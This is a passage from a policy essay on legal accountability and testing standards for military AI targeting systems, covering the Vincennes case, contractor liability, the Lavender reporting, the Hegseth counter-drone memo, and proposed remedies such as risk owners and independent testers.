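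Command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and an operator who honestly mistakes a lorry for a tank has usually not committed one. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent or, in the view of some courts, recklessness. Command responsibility would therefore probably not apply to the mortar case, however poor the testing was. It might apply if the commander learned that crews were firing on marks without looking at the video and let them continue. Military discipline covers more conduct than this. American service members can be charged with negligent dereliction of duty, which could apply to an officer who ignored a known limit on the detector's use.

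State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders, so it can be responsible for a failure spread across five people. But the state must still have breached an international obligation. Attackers must take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, and a reasonable mistake after such precautions may not break any rule. A record that an official chose to skip an available three-week test would help show that the precautions fell short.

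Enforcement is weaker, because victims can seldom sue a foreign state over its military operations, and another state can bring a case only before a court whose jurisdiction both states accept. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* misread data from the ship's Aegis system, which ran on human-written software, and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. The United States settled in 1996 and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

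Relatives of the passengers also sued the companies that built Aegis. A US appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because they arose from combat. The Supreme Court set out a second defence for suppliers in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about.

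This defence is hard to apply to a learned model. The government specified a recall and a false-mark rate for the detector, but nobody in government approved the parameters that led it to mistake timber for a gun barrel, so a court might decide that the government never approved the design. The appendix would help the developer on the third condition, though a court could ask whether a figure buried there counts as a warning.

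The government itself could claim against the developer only for what the contract required. Under the standard US clause for supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that NSPM-11's pillars, including assurance, will become contract requirements, which would give agencies more to enforce. Ending a contract protects later missions but doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done.

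Alliances add another gap. If a British crew acted on marks from an American detector, the United Kingdom would answer for the crew's actions. Under the general rules of state responsibility, the United States would share responsibility only if it had helped while knowing the circumstances of the wrongful act. An ally that relies on a system supplied without its test record may therefore carry most of the legal risk.

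### Lavender and the sample check

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, which they described as an AI system for marking suspected militants in Gaza. Abraham's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked up to 37,000 people at one stage of the war. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system was right in about 90% of cases, after which the army allowed wide use of its lists. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

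The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the conditions of international law and the military's own orders.

If the officers' account is right, the sample check did measure the error rate, but it was put to the wrong use. Suppose staff checked 400 names and found 40 wrong. The 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,700 to 4,900 people on a list of 37,000. The check could estimate how many names were wrong, but the individual review was meant to find which ones, so 90% accuracy was a reason to keep that review. Confirming that a person is a man would catch only the errors in which the system had marked a woman.

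The 90% figure also depends on what counted as correct. The staff presumably compared the system's output with other intelligence about each person, which is a much weaker test oracle than a tracker on a vehicle. The officers said the threshold for marking someone changed over time, and a lower threshold would have made the earlier sample an unreliable guide to the system's later accuracy.

If the military's account is right, analysts never stopped checking each target, and the sample had no such effect. The public evidence can't settle the dispute, because it consists of anonymous testimony and official statements that contradict it. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name, and the document that authorised the lists, would do much to settle it. If the officers are right, whoever decided that a sample could replace individual checks bears the main responsibility, more than an analyst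 who had 20 seconds to check a name.

### When lighter testing is justified

Testing every system to the same standard would also be a mistake. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone equipment that treats delay as a risk in itself. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises its rules. Officials are to grant interim or time-limited approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk, while the longer paperwork continues. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Each approval hurdle must have a deadline and someone responsible for it. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy".

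The reasoning is sound when people would die because of the delay. Suppose drones kill one person a month at a base and a new jammer would halve that. Delaying the jammer for a four-month test would lead to two more deaths on average, so the test would have to prevent at least as much harm to be worthwhile. A two-week test of the worst hazards, followed by more testing while the base uses the jammer, would probably be better.

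Under the memo, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. ExecutiveGov describes no matching duty for an official who approves a system on thin evidence, so an official who wants to avoid trouble will find it easier to approve. Requiring a signed reason in both cases would take a few minutes.

Critics of the test office cuts also accept some tailoring. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, concedes that some experimental and research contracts might not need testing or risk assessments, but she regards independent assessment of companies' claims as a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. The difficult cases are systems that start as experiments and move into military or safety-critical use. Light testing of the detector would be reasonable for a training range and perhaps for warnings, but the commander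 in the mortar case put it to a different use without new test evidence.

### What each remedy would have changed

| Remedy | Likely effect in the mortar case | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A named risk owner | One officer would have had to accept both the untested update and the link to the mortars | The officer might have accepted them anyway |
| Published waivers | Somebody outside the programme could have asked why the update skipped its tests | The question might have come after the deaths |
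| Independent testers | New tests might have exposed the errors on timber lorries | Too few such lorries in the test set |
| Shared incident reports | The crew would have known about the two earlier mistakes | The first mistake, which has to happen before anyone can report it |
| A minimum set by statute | The Barrier Removal Board could not have waived the retest | A poor test that still satisfied the law |

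Naming an owner is the easiest of these and would probably have helped most here, because the dangerous figure was already in the developer's appendix. The owner's duties would have to include reading the supplier's account of known weaknesses and approving any new use. The UK Ministry of Defence has partly done this by appointing senior officers to oversee compliance with JSP 936. In the United States, Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that DoD suffered from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". GAO has asked Congress to make the department act on an older recommendation to define which organisations do which AI work.

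Independent testers would have needed to test the system on enough timber lorries. At an error rate of 6%, a test with 10 lorries has a 46% chance of producing at least one wrong mark, while a test with 60 has a 98% chance. Independence also depends on where Congress puts the testers. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This would not be unusual, since the military services already have their own test agencies. But the command would be testing drones while being judged by how fast it fields them, which is a reason to restore some of DOT&E's staff.

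Publishing every waiver in full could show an enemy which systems have had the least testing. DoD could instead publish how many waivers there are, what kind of requirement each one set aside and when each one expires, and give the details to Congress. Section 1061 already provides for giving Congress the details, but only for waivers under Directive 3000.09. Extending it to the Barrier Removal Board's decisions on testing would be a small change to the law.

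Most current US provisions require DoD to tell Congress what it has done but set no minimum for the tests themselves. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into statute, so that neither the department nor the board could waive them on its own authority.

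As a statutory minimum, Congress could forbid a unit to use new software to direct weapons until testers outside the programme have repeated the main tests on that version and for that use. It could allow an urgent exception that lapses after 90 days. In the mortar case, the unit could have kept the update for warnings, but the commander would have needed either the three-week test or a signed exception before sending marks to the mortars. A fixed recall requirement of 90% would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others, and a law that only demanded "rigorous testing" would change little because DoD already promises that.
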